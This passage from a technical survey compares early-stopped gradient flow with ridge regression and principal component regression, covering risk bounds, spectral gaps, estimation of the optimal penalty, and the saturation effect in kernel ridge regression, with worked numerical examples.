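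The best place within the gap also differs between ridge and gradient flow. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, ridge does best at their geometric mean, λ = 0.0316, where it leaves out 3.1% at the top and keeps 3.1% at the bottom. Gradient flow does best at t ≈ 5.25, where it leaves out 0.5% at the top and keeps 0.5% at the bottom. Setting λ = 1/t = 0.19 matches that run poorly, because ridge then leaves out 16% at the top, a difference of 0.155 in the shrinkage factor. At λ = 0.0316 the factors differ by only 0.025 in each direction. When the gap is wide and the signal is at the top, a λ smaller than 1/t is the better choice.

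A stopping time of the form "logarithm divided by eigenvalue" is also what Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, use for random-feature models. These are networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only a linear output layer. With inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues form groups, one for each polynomial degree j that the network can represent, and the eigenvalue of group j is of order d^(−j−1). Neighbouring groups are therefore at least a factor of order d apart. (Random-feature versions of diffusion models, which generate images, can have separated groups as well.)

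In their setting, a very wide network learns from labels that a narrower network with m features has produced. If the true function belongs to a single group with eigenvalue s, they stop gradient flow at

t = (ln m + ln(1/E))/s

where E is the narrower network's error. By then gradient flow has left out only a fraction E/m of the labels' component in that group. In the next group it has kept a fraction of order ln(d)/d at most, which vanishes as d grows. Oliveira and Paquette describe this as a spectral cutoff. It works less well when the true function has parts in several groups, which may need incompatible stopping times.

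### Principal component regression as the common limit

As the gap widens around 1/t and λ, the shrinkage factors of both methods approach 1 in the leading directions and 0 in the others. Principal component regression has exactly these limiting factors, because it performs ordinary least squares in the leading directions and sets the other coefficients to zero. By the bounds above, gradient flow's factors are within exp(−ts_k) of 1 in the leading directions and within ts_{k+1} of 0 in the others. Ridge's factors are within λ/(s_k + λ) of 1 in the leading directions and within s_{k+1}/λ of 0 in the others.

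*Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) uses ridge regression to approximate this limit. The ridge factor rises smoothly with s and equals one half at s = λ. A function that sends everything above one half to 1 and everything below it to 0 would therefore turn the ridge factors into an exact projection onto the directions with s > λ. Even a crude approximation to that function, such as the cubic 3r² − 2r³, turns factors r of 0.969 and 0.031 into 0.997 and 0.003. Each extra power of r requires another ridge solve, but the method doesn't require computing the eigenvectors.

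How much can the hard cut cost? Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, compared ridge at strength λ with principal component regression that keeps every direction with s ≥ λ. They proved that the in-sample prediction error of principal component regression is at most four times that of ridge, for any true coefficients and any λ. The proof is short and treats each direction separately:

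- If s ≥ λ, principal component regression has no bias and a variance of σ²/n. Ridge keeps at least half of the fit, so its variance is at least a quarter of σ²/n.
- If s < λ, principal component regression has no variance and a squared bias of s(v'β)². Ridge leaves out more than half of the fit, so its squared bias is more than a quarter of that.

Kim and colleagues extend the argument to every method whose shrinkage factor lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as the eigenvalue s increases. They place the cut where the factor passes one half, which is s = ln(2)/t for gradient flow. A run stopped at t = 31.6 therefore corresponds to a fit that keeps the directions with eigenvalues above 0.022, and the in-sample error of this fit is at most four times that of the stopped run.

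Ridge's error can be arbitrarily many times that of principal component regression. In an example by Dhillon and colleagues, one eigenvalue is larger than all the others, which are equal, and the true coefficients lie entirely along the first direction. If the large eigenvalue is 10, the other 1,000 are 1, the true coefficient is 11 and σ²/n = 1, principal component regression with one direction has an error of 1. Their argument shows that ridge's error exceeds 10 for every λ, and the numerical minimum is about 127, at λ near 2.9. Gradient flow does better but still has an error of about 55 at its best stopping time. With eigenvalues only a factor of 10 apart, neither method can fit the strong direction well without also fitting noise in the 1,000 weak ones.

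Kim and colleagues also generalise this example, and their theorem centres on the required gap. For a given δ, they measure the gap as the ratio of the eigenvalue at which a method's shrinkage factor first reaches 1 − δ to the eigenvalue at which it is still only δ, as in the table of gaps above. If that ratio is greater than 1 for a method, they can build a problem with a gap too narrow for it. In their construction, the population covariance has about √n equal small eigenvalues and one slightly larger eigenvalue whose direction carries part of the signal. A smooth shrinkage factor must either lose that part of the signal or admit noise from about √n directions, so its prediction error is at least of order 1/√n. Principal component regression can keep the direction with the larger eigenvalue and drop those with the small ones, which gives an error of order 1/n.

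This is a constructed worst case, and it assumes the threshold falls in exactly the right place. A factor of four in the opposite direction would also be a large loss in practice. When Dhillon and colleagues tested their bound on synthetic data with 100 features and on two real data sets, the ratio of the errors stayed below four and was often below one. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) replaces the choice of how many components to keep with early-stopped gradient descent on all of them, and finds broadly similar predictive performance. So the three methods can be close on ordinary data, even though principal component regression has the best guarantee.

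### Gaps in the sample and in the population

Everything so far concerns the eigenvalues of X'X/n, which describe the training sample. They can give a very different picture from the population's eigenvalues.

Suppose that the population has one eigenvalue of 1 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, a ratio of 1,000, and that we draw n = 1,000 examples. The matrix X'X/n has at most 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues. The weak directions have a total variance of 100, which is spread over about 1,000 sample eigenvalues, so each is about 0.1 instead of 0.001. The largest sample eigenvalue is about 1.1, so the ratio in the sample is only about 11. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that, up to constant factors, the larger sample eigenvalues equal the population eigenvalues plus 1/n times the sum of the eigenvalues in the far tail.

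As a result, gradient flow stopped at t = 31.6 keeps about 96% of the sample's fit in the weak directions, rather than the 3% calculated from the population eigenvalue of 0.001. The check above therefore requires products ts computed from the sample's eigenvalues, not from a model of the population.

The small eigenvalues also shrink the estimate in the strong direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, use error bounds for ridge in which the effective ridge strength is

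λ + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} ρ_i

where k is the smallest index at which this quantity is at least a certain constant times ρ_{k+1}. In the example, the tail adds 0.1. Ridge at λ = 0.0316 therefore recovers about 88% of the true leading coefficient, not 97%. With no penalty at all, or with gradient flow run to convergence, the figure is still only about 91%. Someone who places λ carefully inside a gap may find that the tail has already imposed a larger penalty than the one they chose.

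The leading eigenvector also changes. A standard formula from random-matrix theory gives about 0.91 for the squared cosine of the angle between the sample's first eigenvector and the population's, so about 9% of the squared length of the sample's eigenvector lies in the weak directions. The agreement worsens with a weaker signal or fewer examples, and below a certain threshold the sample's first eigenvector has essentially no relation to the population's. The change at this threshold is called the BBP transition, after the mathematicians Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

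Sampling error mixes eigenvectors most where the population eigenvalues are nearly equal. Gradient flow and ridge are fairly robust to this mixing because they shrink directions with similar eigenvalues by similar factors, so it matters little how the sample divides the signal between them. Principal component regression is more sensitive to it if the threshold falls inside a cluster of eigenvalues. Kim and colleagues give a noise-free example in which the true signal lies along one strong direction and many other directions share a smaller eigenvalue. When that shared eigenvalue is just below the threshold, the prediction error is positive, because the sample has mixed a little of the other directions into the strong one. Raising the shared eigenvalue to just above the threshold reduces the error to zero.

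### A signal that stands out only for a time

In the population example, whether the signal's direction is recoverable depends on the number of examples, but it can also depend on training time. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, study least squares with vector labels, so that the coefficients form a square matrix. The true matrix is θvv', where v is a unit vector and θ is the strength of the signal, and the labels contain independent noise. The data have only two distinct eigenvalues. In the main example these are 1 and 0.01, each in half of the directions, and there are as many training examples as features.

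Coeurdoux and colleagues add the learned coefficient matrix to its transpose and follow the eigenvalues of the sum, not those of X'X/n, during training. Noise produces a continuous band of eigenvalues. If the signal is visible, one eigenvalue lies outside the band, and its eigenvector overlaps with v. If no eigenvalue lies outside the band, the top eigenvector gives no information about v.

The noise behaves very differently in the two groups. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the standard deviation of the fitted noise is proportional to

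(1 − exp(−ts))/√s.

At t = 5, this is 0.99 in the fast directions and 0.49 in the slow ones. At t = 100 it is 1 and 6.3, and at convergence 1 and 10. Gradient flow has fitted almost all of the signal in the fast directions by t = 5. After that, the signal in the slow directions still grows, but so does the noise there, and the band widens until it may cover the signal's eigenvalue again. (The training also starts from random coefficients, which add noise of their own and take until well after t = 100 to fade in the slow directions.)

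When θ is small, the signal's eigenvalue never separates from the band, and when θ is large, it separates and stays separate. For values in between, such as θ = 6, it stands apart only from some time t₁ to a later time t₂. Coeurdoux and colleagues derive an exact condition for separation at each t. Their numerical results support the conjecture that these are the only three possibilities. In every case they computed, the overlap between the eigenvector and v is largest strictly between t₁ and t₂, so there is a best time to stop.

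The spread of the data's eigenvalues creates the window. If all the eigenvalues are equal, a signal that emerges never disappears. The window exists only when the two eigenvalues are far enough apart, and as they move further apart, a wider range of signal strengths has one. Detection is harder with fewer examples. The weakest signal that is ever visible has θ = 1.69 when there are as many examples as features, but about 41 when there is one example per hundred features.

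A signal can also appear and then vanish when the eigenvalues do not form two sharply separated groups. In simulations with a continuous power-law spectrum, signals of strength 2 and 3 were visible only for a time, a signal of strength 10 remained visible, and signals of strength 1 or less never appeared. In a two-layer nonlinear network with θ = 15, the signal emerged in both layers at about t = 0.5 and was gone by t = 20. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect of step size, in which an isolated eigenvalue detaches from the band and then merges with it again as the steps get larger.

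However, an isolated eigenvalue isn't proof of learning. When Coeurdoux and colleagues trained a small attention model, one of its three weight matrices developed isolated eigenvalues whose eigenvectors overlapped with v no more than expected by chance. Their analysis measures how well the direction v can be recovered, and they leave the link to prediction error for future work.

They analyse only gradient flow, but a ridge penalty would probably have a similar effect, because the standard deviation of its fitted noise is proportional to √s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1, the geometric mean of the two eigenvalues, this factor is 0.91 in both groups, and ridge keeps 91% of the signal in the fast directions. As λ falls towards zero, the factor in the slow directions rises to 10, as it does when gradient flow runs to convergence. A signal visible only for a range of stopping times should therefore also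 be visible only for a range of ridge strengths, with the best λ somewhere between the two groups of eigenvalues.

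## Comparing prediction error when the signal is spread evenly

Two fits can have visibly different coefficients and still be about equally accurate. A shrinkage factor that is a little too large lets in more noise but keeps more of the signal, and the two effects partly cancel. Gradient flow and ridge can therefore have similar prediction errors even when the eigenvalues have no gap.

### A bound that holds for every signal

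The expected squared error of the coefficients is a sum over the eigen-directions. Substituting the two shrinkage factors into the formula for bias and variance gives the term for direction i:

gradient flow: (v_i'β)² exp(−2ts_i) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−ts_i))²/s_i

ridge: (v_i'β)² λ²/(s_i + λ)² + (σ²/n) s_i/(s_i + λ)²

Ali and colleagues prove that if λ = 1/t, the error of gradient flow is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge. This holds for every true coefficient vector, every design matrix and every t.

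The proof compares the two methods one direction at a time. With x = ts_i, gradient flow leaves out the fraction exp(−x) of the signal and ridge leaves out 1/(1 + x), which is at least as large, so gradient flow's bias is never larger than ridge's. Gradient flow keeps at most 1.2985 times as much of the full fit as ridge does, so its variance is at most 1.2985² times as large, which is just under 1.6862. The 1.6862 bound therefore holds for both the squared bias and the variance in every direction, and so for their sum over all directions.

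It also holds for in-sample prediction error, which multiplies each term by s_i for both methods.

The ratio of gradient flow's error to ridge's comes close to its upper bound of 1.6862 only if there is almost no signal and the positive eigenvalues all lie near 1.79/t. But with no signal the best fit is zero, so there is no reason to train for that long. Ridge's error has no similar bound relative to gradient flow's. At an eigenvalue of 10/t, ridge's squared bias is about four million times that of gradient flow, so with a strong signal and very little noise, ridge at λ = 1/t can be worse by an enormous factor.

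### New inputs

Out-of-sample error is harder to bound. For a fixed β, the squared bias of gradient flow's predictions is

β' exp(−tX'X/n) Σ exp(−tX'X/n) β

where Σ is the population covariance matrix. Unless the sample and the population have the same eigenvectors, this expression contains products of errors from different directions. Those errors can cancel in one method's predictions and not in the other's. Ali and colleagues say that their proof breaks down here, and they leave open whether the bound holds.

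It can fail in their setting, which allows any training inputs and any Σ. Take two features whose sample eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, with true coefficients 5.5 and 1, and set t = 10 and λ = 0.1. On average, ridge shrinks the first coefficient by 1/11 and the second by half, so it underestimates both by 0.5. If every new input is a multiple of (1, −1), these errors cancel. Gradient flow shrinks the first coefficient by almost nothing and the second by 37%, so its errors don't cancel. If σ²/n = 0.001 and the multiples have mean square 1, gradient flow's prediction error is 0.140, which is 42 times ridge's 0.0033.

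This example works only if new inputs vary quite differently from the training inputs. When both come from the same population, Wu and colleagues prove a constant-factor bound that holds for every signal under some conditions on the distribution, but they don't specify the constant.

Averaging over isotropic signals removes the problem. Suppose that β has mean zero, an expected squared length of r², and an expected square of r²/p along every direction, with no correlation between directions. The products of errors from different directions then average to zero. What remains is

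Σ_i w_i [(r²/p)(1 − g_i)² + (σ²/n) g_i²/s_i]

where g_i is again the shrinkage factor and w_i is the population variance along the sample eigenvector v_i. The weights are the same for both methods, so the factor 1.6862 applies to out-of-sample error as well, on average over such signals.

### Why tuned ridge is the best possible method here

If the isotropic signal and the noise are both normally distributed, one can work out the best estimator exactly. Given the data, the most probable coefficient vector minimises

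(1/2σ²)||y − Xb||² + (p/2r²)||b||².

Multiplying by σ²/n turns this into the ridge objective with

λ* = σ²p/(n r²).

The distribution of β given the data is normal, so its most probable value is also its mean. The mean minimises expected squared error among all estimators, linear or not. The same is true of predictions, since a prediction is a linear function of the coefficients. Ridge at λ* is therefore optimal for new inputs whatever their covariance matrix. (Below, "tuned ridge" means ridge at λ*.)

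Without normality, ridge at λ* is still the best of all methods that work by shrinking each direction. Completing the square in the bracket above gives

(σ²/n) · [1/(s + λ*) + ((s + λ*)/(sλ*)) · (g − s/(s + λ*))²].

The part with 1/(s + λ*) is the same for every method, and the squared part is zero only when g equals the ridge factor at λ*. A method that isn't linear in the labels may still do better. For example, a signal with a few large coefficients in random positions is isotropic in this sense, but a method designed to find them could beat ridge.

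### The best stopping time against the best penalty

The formula also gives the cost of early stopping. Stop gradient flow at t = τ/λ*, where τ is a multiplier to be chosen, and write x = s/λ*. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the error of gradient flow exceeds that of tuned ridge by the fraction

(1 − (1 + x)exp(−τx))²/x.

Ali and colleagues take τ = 1, the usual pairing. The fraction then has a maximum of 0.2147, at x ≈ 3.2. So gradient flow at its best stopping time has between 1 and 1.2147 times the error of tuned ridge, for coefficient error and both kinds of prediction error.

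*Accelerated Gradient Flow* (Sheng and Ali, 2022), a paper mainly about momentum, improves the bound to 1.0786 by letting τ vary. The τ with the smallest worst case over all eigenvalues is about 0.457. This changes the pairing from λ* = 1/t to λ* = 0.457/t, so for a given penalty, training stops in less than half the time.

| s/λ* | Tuned ridge keeps | Flow at t = 1/λ* keeps | Extra error | Flow at t = 0.457/λ* keeps | Extra error |
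| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.02% | 0.045 | 2.6% |
| 0.68 | 0.405 | 0.493 | 3.3% | 0.267 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 17.6% | 0.599 | 2.1% |
| 3.2 | 0.762 | 0.959 | 21.5% | 0.768 | 0.02% |
| 9.8 | 0.907 | 1.000 | 10.2% | 0.989 | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.0% | 1.000 | 1.0% |

At t = 1/λ*, gradient flow keeps more than the optimal amount in every direction. If it stops sooner, it keeps too little in weak directions and still somewhat too much in strong ones, but the largest loss is much smaller. Times well short of 1/λ are therefore worth trying when replacing a well-tuned ridge model with early stopping. The best time depends on the spectrum, and Ali and colleagues found no simple formula for it.

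### Simulated errors

Real spectra spread over many values of s/λ*, so the loss is usually well below the worst case. In the simulation by Ali and colleagues described earlier, with 500 examples, 1,000 independent Gaussian features and σ² = r² = 1, the error at the best stopping time was 1.0036 times the error at the best ridge strength. They used 200 values of each tuning parameter, evenly spaced on a log scale from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰.

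A user who tunes each method separately would thus get a prediction error about a third of a per cent higher with early stopping than with ridge. Away from the best settings, the ratio of the two errors reached 1.2164 when λ = 1/t, as given earlier, but only 1.0050 when the two coefficient vectors had equal length.

Part of this agreement comes from directions in which neither method can recover any signal. With 500 examples, at least half of the 1,000 eigenvalues are zero, and the signal lost in those directions accounts for 0.5 of tuned ridge's total error of about 0.78. In the remaining directions, the error of the best stopped fit is still only about 1% higher than that of tuned ridge.

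Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 examples and 500 features, with correlated features, and with features drawn from heavy-tailed and two-valued distributions. The largest error ratio in any setting was 1.4158 at λ = 1/t and 1.0371 for fits with coefficient vectors of equal length. They also derived the limits of these errors as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. For independent Gaussian features, the limiting curves were indistinguishable from those computed at these sample sizes. With heavy-tailed features, the computed errors approached their limits more slowly.

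### Early stopping almost never matches tuned ridge exactly

Stark and Steinberger (2025) reach a seemingly different conclusion in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*. Under the same assumption of an isotropic signal, they prove that gradient descent without a penalty cannot match the error of tuned ridge at any stopping time, except in degenerate cases.

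The reason is the squared part of the error formula, which must be zero in every direction along which new inputs vary. For k steps of size ε, this requires

(1 − εs)^k = λ*/(s + λ*)

at every positive eigenvalue. If all positive eigenvalues are equal, one can choose ε and k to satisfy it. For gradient flow, the time is t = ln(1 + s/λ*)/s. If the eigenvalues differ, Stark and Steinberger argue that each requires its own step size.

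Their proof omits the case in which 1 − εs is negative and k is even. With λ* = 1 and eigenvalues of about 5.56 and 1.44, two steps of size 0.25 give the same shrinkage factors as tuned ridge, 0.848 and 0.590. But such a match requires a step size above 1/s₁, and no constant step size can match tuned ridge at three different positive eigenvalues. So the result holds for practically all real data, and for gradient flow it needs only two different eigenvalues.

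### How much the difference matters

The shortfall can be small, as in Stark and Steinberger's simulation. They averaged 1,000 runs, each with 500 examples and 1,000 independent standard normal features. They set σ² = 2 and r² = 4, so λ* = 1. The error of plain gradient descent fell and then rose.

The formulas above give approximate prediction errors, excluding the noise in new labels. With all coefficients at zero, the error is 4. Gradient flow lowers it to about 2.85 at t = 0.62, but by convergence it is back at 4, so a fully trained model predicts no better than one that always outputs zero. Tuned ridge has an error of 2.83, so the best stopped fit has about 0.6% higher error.

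Sheng and Ali describe tuned gradient flow and tuned ridge as having "really no difference" in estimation error, while Stark and Steinberger say that early stopping cannot be nearly efficient. Their mathematical results are compatible. Stark and Steinberger count any fixed shortfall as a failure because they compare early stopping with a method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as training continues. When choosing a method, a shortfall of 0.6% rarely matters, and for an isotropic signal the shortfall never needs to exceed 7.9%.

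Besides, nobody knows λ* exactly, because it depends on the noise variance and the signal strength. Suppose that we run ridge at ρλ* instead of λ*. By the same formula, its error exceeds the optimum by at most the fraction

(1 − ρ)²/(4ρ).

This is 12.5% if λ is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At a factor of 1.74, it is 7.9%, the same as the worst case for gradient flow at τ = 0.457. A moderate mistake in the ridge strength can thus cost as much as the change of method. (Choosing the stopping time badly costs something too, so this is not an argument for early stopping.)

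In practice, people try a finite list of settings and keep the best. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021) compare such lists for isotropic signals in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*. One list contains the first k iterates of gradient descent, and the other contains k ridge fits with evenly spaced values of λ. From each list, they take the fit with the smallest expected coefficient error and measure how much its error exceeds that of tuned ridge.

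Either list can have a smaller excess than the other by an arbitrarily large factor. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a) with a below 1 and the noise is weak, gradient descent can have the smaller excess. If a is above 1, ridge can. In a numerical test with a million examples, a million features and k = 100, the ratio of the two excesses rose and fell as λ* changed, partly because ridge does very well whenever one of its grid values is near λ*.

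These are ratios of excess errors, so a huge ratio may compare two negligible errors. But they show that ridge's optimality at λ* is little guide to how well it performs on a coarse grid that misses λ*. An evenly spaced grid has few values near zero, which is where λ* lies when the noise is weak. When all eigenvalues are equal, Richards and colleagues find that the list of k fits that does best in the worst case comes from gradient descent with a decreasing step size, not from either of the lists they compared.

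### Training longer with a penalty

One can also run gradient descent on the ridge objective itself. Stark and Steinberger show that if the ridge strength is at least λ*, the expected out-of-sample error then falls with every step. Stopping early can only make the predictions worse. Their proof assumes an isotropic signal, a start at zero and a step size of at most 1/(s₁ + λ). (It also allows a random start that is itself isotropic.)

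After k steps, the shrinkage factor is

[s/(s + λ)] · [1 − (1 − ε(s + λ))^k].

The shrinkage factor starts at zero and rises towards s/(s + λ). When λ ≥ λ*, this limit is no larger than the optimal factor s/(s + λ*), so every step brings the fit closer to the optimum. Variance still rises during training, but the squared bias falls by more. If λ is below λ*, the factors eventually pass their optimal values, and stopping early can help again.

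In the simulation, the error of the penalised run with λ = λ* fell steadily towards that of tuned ridge. The formulas give a training time of about 0.9 for the penalised run to match the best plain run, which stops at 0.62. After that, the penalised run continues to improve slightly, so there is no need to find the right moment to stop. If λ is too large, the error still never rises, but the run converges to a ridge fit that shrinks too much. With λ = 2λ*, the final error can be up to 12.5% above the optimum.

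For step sizes between 1/(s₁ + λ) and 2/(s₁ + λ), the error still falls from one even-numbered step to the next. The result depends on the shape of the signal, and Stark and Steinberger note that it fails when β is parallel to the leading eigenvector.

### Estimating the optimal ridge strength

The remaining problem is to find λ*. Stark and Steinberger estimate σ² and r² from the training data, extending a method that Dicker had developed for normally distributed data. Let m₁ be the average of the p eigenvalues s_i and m₂ the average of their squares. For an isotropic signal, the expected values of two simple quantities are

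||y||²/n: r²m₁ + σ²

||X'y||²/n²: r²m₂ + (p/n)σ²m₁.

These are two equations in two unknowns. With D = m₂ − (p/n)m₁², the solution is

r² = [||X'y||²/n² − (p/n)m₁||y||²/n]/D

σ² = [m₂||y||²/n − m₁||X'y||²/n²]/D.

The estimate of λ* is the estimated σ² divided by the estimated r², times p/n. For their theorems, Stark and Steinberger restrict this estimate to a fixed interval that contains the true λ*.

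In their simulation setting, m₁ is about 1 and m₂ is about 3, so D is about 1. The expected value of ||y||²/n is about 6, and that of ||X'y||²/n² is about 16. The formulas then give r² = 16 − 12 = 4, σ² = 18 − 16 = 2 and λ* = (2/4) · 2 = 1, which are the true values.

Stark and Steinberger prove that, under moderate conditions on the data, the estimates of σ² and r² converge to the true values as n and p grow in proportion. The error of ridge with the estimated penalty strength then converges to that of tuned ridge. For penalised gradient descent, the effect of using the estimate instead of λ* vanishes at any given number of steps. It vanishes at all steps at once if the step size uses a suitable upper bound on s₁.

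Most of the computation goes into m₂, which takes about as much as one exact ridge fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others, takes roughly that much for every candidate value of λ, or about 100 times as much for a grid of 100 values. However, when computing m₂ exactly is feasible, an exact ridge fit usually is too, and gradient descent is then unnecessary. On larger problems, one can approximate m₂ by drawing a few vectors z with random entries of ±1 and averaging ||X'Xz/n||²/p. Each vector takes about as much computation as one gradient step.

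Stark and Steinberger also prove that the estimates of σ² and r² are consistent when β is fixed rather than random, provided that β has no special alignment with the population's strong or weak directions and p grows more slowly than n^(5/4). If β lies mostly along the leading directions, ||X'y||² is larger than the equations imply. The formulas then overestimate the signal and underestimate the noise, so the estimated ridge strength is smaller than the isotropic rule requires.

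## Comparing prediction error when the signal sits in the leading directions

Tuned ridge is the best possible method for an isotropic signal, but not necessarily for one that lies mainly in the leading directions. The two methods' shrinkage factors look most alike in these directions, where ridge leaves out the fraction λ/(s + λ) of the signal and gradient flow leaves out exp(−ts). Both fractions may be a few percent or less, but if the signal is strong compared with the noise, they can account for much of the prediction error.

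To cut the part of the signal it leaves out by a factor of ten, ridge needs a λ about ten times smaller. This increases the fit in the weak directions about tenfold, and so the variance from those directions about a hundredfold. For the same reduction, gradient flow only needs to run for another 2.3/s units of time.

### One strong direction and a thousand weak ones

Take one direction with eigenvalue 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and a thousand directions with eigenvalue 0.001 and no signal. Let σ²/n be 0.001. The formula for in-sample prediction error then gives

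ridge: (λ/(1 + λ))² + 0.001/(1 + λ)² + (0.001/(0.001 + λ))²

gradient flow: exp(−2t) + 0.001(1 − exp(−t))² + (1 − exp(−0.001t))²

The three terms are the signal left out, the noise fitted in the strong direction, and the noise fitted in the thousand weak directions. Setting every coefficient to zero gives an error of 1, and the full least-squares fit gives 1.001.

| Method | Signal left out | Noise, strong direction | Noise, weak directions | Total error |
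| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge at its best, λ = 0.032 | 0.00096 | 0.00094 | 0.00092 | 0.0028 |
| Ridge applied twice at its best, λ = 0.125 | 0.00015 | 0.00098 | 0.00025 | 0.0014 |
| Gradient flow at its best, t = 5.8 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 0.00003 | 0.0010 |
| Gradient flow at t = 1/0.032 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00095 | 0.0019 |
| Ridge at λ = 1/5.8 | 0.02163 | 0.00073 | 0.00003 | 0.0224 |

At their best settings, ridge keeps 96.9% of the fit in the strong direction and gradient flow keeps 99.7%, yet ridge has 2.7 times the error of gradient flow. Gradient flow's error is within 4% of 0.001, the exact error of principal component regression with one component.

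Under the usual calibration, λ = 1/t, replacing tuned gradient flow with ridge multiplies the prediction error by about 22, while replacing tuned ridge with gradient flow lowers the error by about 30%. If only ridge software is available, fitting ridge a second time to the residuals, as described earlier, halves the error of the best single fit.

Wu and colleagues give an approximation to the in-sample error, accurate up to constant factors, which explains the difference. Let k be the number of eigenvalues above λ, and write β_i for the true coefficient in direction i. Ridge's error is about

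λ² Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/s_i + Σ_{i>k} s_iβ_i² + (σ²/n)(k + Σ_{i>k} s_i²/λ²).

With λ = 1/t, the approximation for gradient flow is the same except for the first term, which becomes Σ_{i≤k} s_iβ_i² exp(−2ts_i).

In the example, ridge's error is therefore about λ² + 0.001 + 0.000001/λ². The best λ makes the first and last terms equal, at 0.001 each. With λ chosen this way, their sum shrinks only as 1/√n, while the unavoidable noise in the strong direction shrinks as 1/n, so ridge's relative disadvantage grows with more data. With a hundred times as many examples and the same eigenvalues, the best ridge error is about 0.00019 and the best gradient-flow error is about 0.000011, a ratio of 18.

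### Source condition, qualification and saturation

To compare how fast the errors fall as n grows, we need to describe the spectrum and the signal. A common model of the spectrum is a power law, ρ_i ~ i^(−a) with a > 1, for the population eigenvalues. The source condition describes how strongly the signal concentrates in the leading directions. With β_i now the true coefficient along the i-th population eigenvector, a signal has smoothness r if

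Σ_i ρ_i^(1−2r) β_i²

stays below a fixed bound. At r = 0, this requires only that the true predictions have finite variance. At r = 1/2, it requires a coefficient vector of finite length. Larger values force the coefficients in weak directions to be smaller and smaller, and a signal in finitely many directions satisfies the condition for every r. The term "smoothness" comes from kernel regression, where the leading eigenfunctions usually vary slowly with the input. (Papers on kernels often write the exponent as α or s, which equals 2r.)

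Qualification is a property of the method. It is the largest τ for which the part left out, 1 − g(s), satisfies

s^τ (1 − g(s)) ≤ Cλ^τ

at every eigenvalue s, with a constant C that does not depend on λ. For gradient flow, λ stands for 1/t. Ridge has qualification 1: at a fixed eigenvalue, it leaves out an amount proportional to λ, which is far more than any higher power of λ when λ is small. Ridge applied p times has qualification p. For gradient flow, s^τ exp(−ts) never exceeds (τ/e)^τ/t^τ, so the condition holds for every τ and the qualification is infinite.

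Saturation occurs when a signal is smoother than the method can exploit. Ridge's squared bias is of order λ^(2r) for r up to 1. Beyond that it stays at order λ², because the first direction alone contributes about λ²β₁²/ρ₁, however small the other coefficients are. The variance is of order λ^(−1/a)/n, since about λ^(−1/a) eigenvalues exceed λ. Balancing bias against variance gives an error of order

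n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) for r ≤ 1, and n^(−2a/(1+2a)) for r > 1.

Gradient flow has no such ceiling, and its error keeps following the first formula for larger r. *Sharp convergence rates for Spectral methods via the feature space decomposition method* (2025) credits the concept of saturation to Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco (2007). It extends the concept beyond power-law classes by reducing the comparison of two methods on a given problem to comparing two numbers.

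### The proof for kernel ridge regression

For many years, the evidence for saturation was that the best known upper bound on ridge's error stopped improving at r = 1, which left open whether a sharper proof or better tuning could remove the limit. Li, Zhang and Lin (2024) ruled out both in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*. They proved that if r is at least 1, then for any choice of λ that tends to zero as n grows, ridge's error is with high probability at least a constant times n^(−2a/(1+2a)).

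The proof bounds the squared bias and the variance from below. For the bias, Li and colleagues first show that the population covariance can replace the sample covariance with negligible error. The squared bias is then about

λ² Σ_i ρ_iβ_i²/(ρ_i + λ)²,

and the sum stays above a positive constant as λ shrinks, provided the signal is not zero. For the variance, they prove a lower bound proportional to (1/n) Σ_i (ρ_i/(ρ_i + λ))², which is at least of order λ^(−1/a)/n. Replacing the sample covariance is the hard part in both cases, because the error of the replacement must vanish relative to the main term. Proofs of upper bounds can tolerate an error of the same size as the main term.

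The theorem assumes power-law eigenvalues, a mild continuity condition on the kernel, and noise whose variance never drops to zero. It applies to every fixed nonzero signal with r ≥ 1, so it is stronger than the usual worst-case lower bound, which only guarantees that some difficult signal exists.

Li and colleagues also measured how fast the error falls as the sample size n grows. They used the kernel min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1, for which a = 2, and took the second eigenfunction, √2 sin(3πx/2), as the true function. Since this signal lies in a single direction, it satisfies the source condition for every r. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. For several assumed values of r, they set λ proportional to n^(−a/(1+2ar)) and t = 1/λ, ran 100 trials at each sample size, and estimated the rate by fitting error ~ n^(−rate).

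| Assumed r | λ shrinks as | Ridge rate | Gradient-flow rate | Theoretical gradient-flow rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | n^(−0.50) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1 | n^(−0.40) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.33) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.29) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1.75 | n^(−0.25) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The smoother the signal is assumed to be, the more we regularise. This helps gradient flow, because the variance falls and the extra bias is exponentially small. Ridge's rate peaks at 0.80, as the theory predicts, and then declines because the λ² bias dominates. The pattern was the same for the other three eigenfunctions tested, where ridge's rate peaked between 0.76 and 0.80 and gradient flow's reached between 0.84 and 0.90.

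The difference appears in the largest error at any input as well as in the average error. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) compares this largest error for gradient flow and ridge, using the same kernel, a very smooth target and λ = 1/t. Gradient flow again had the smaller error and did not saturate.

### Earlier saturation in large dimensions

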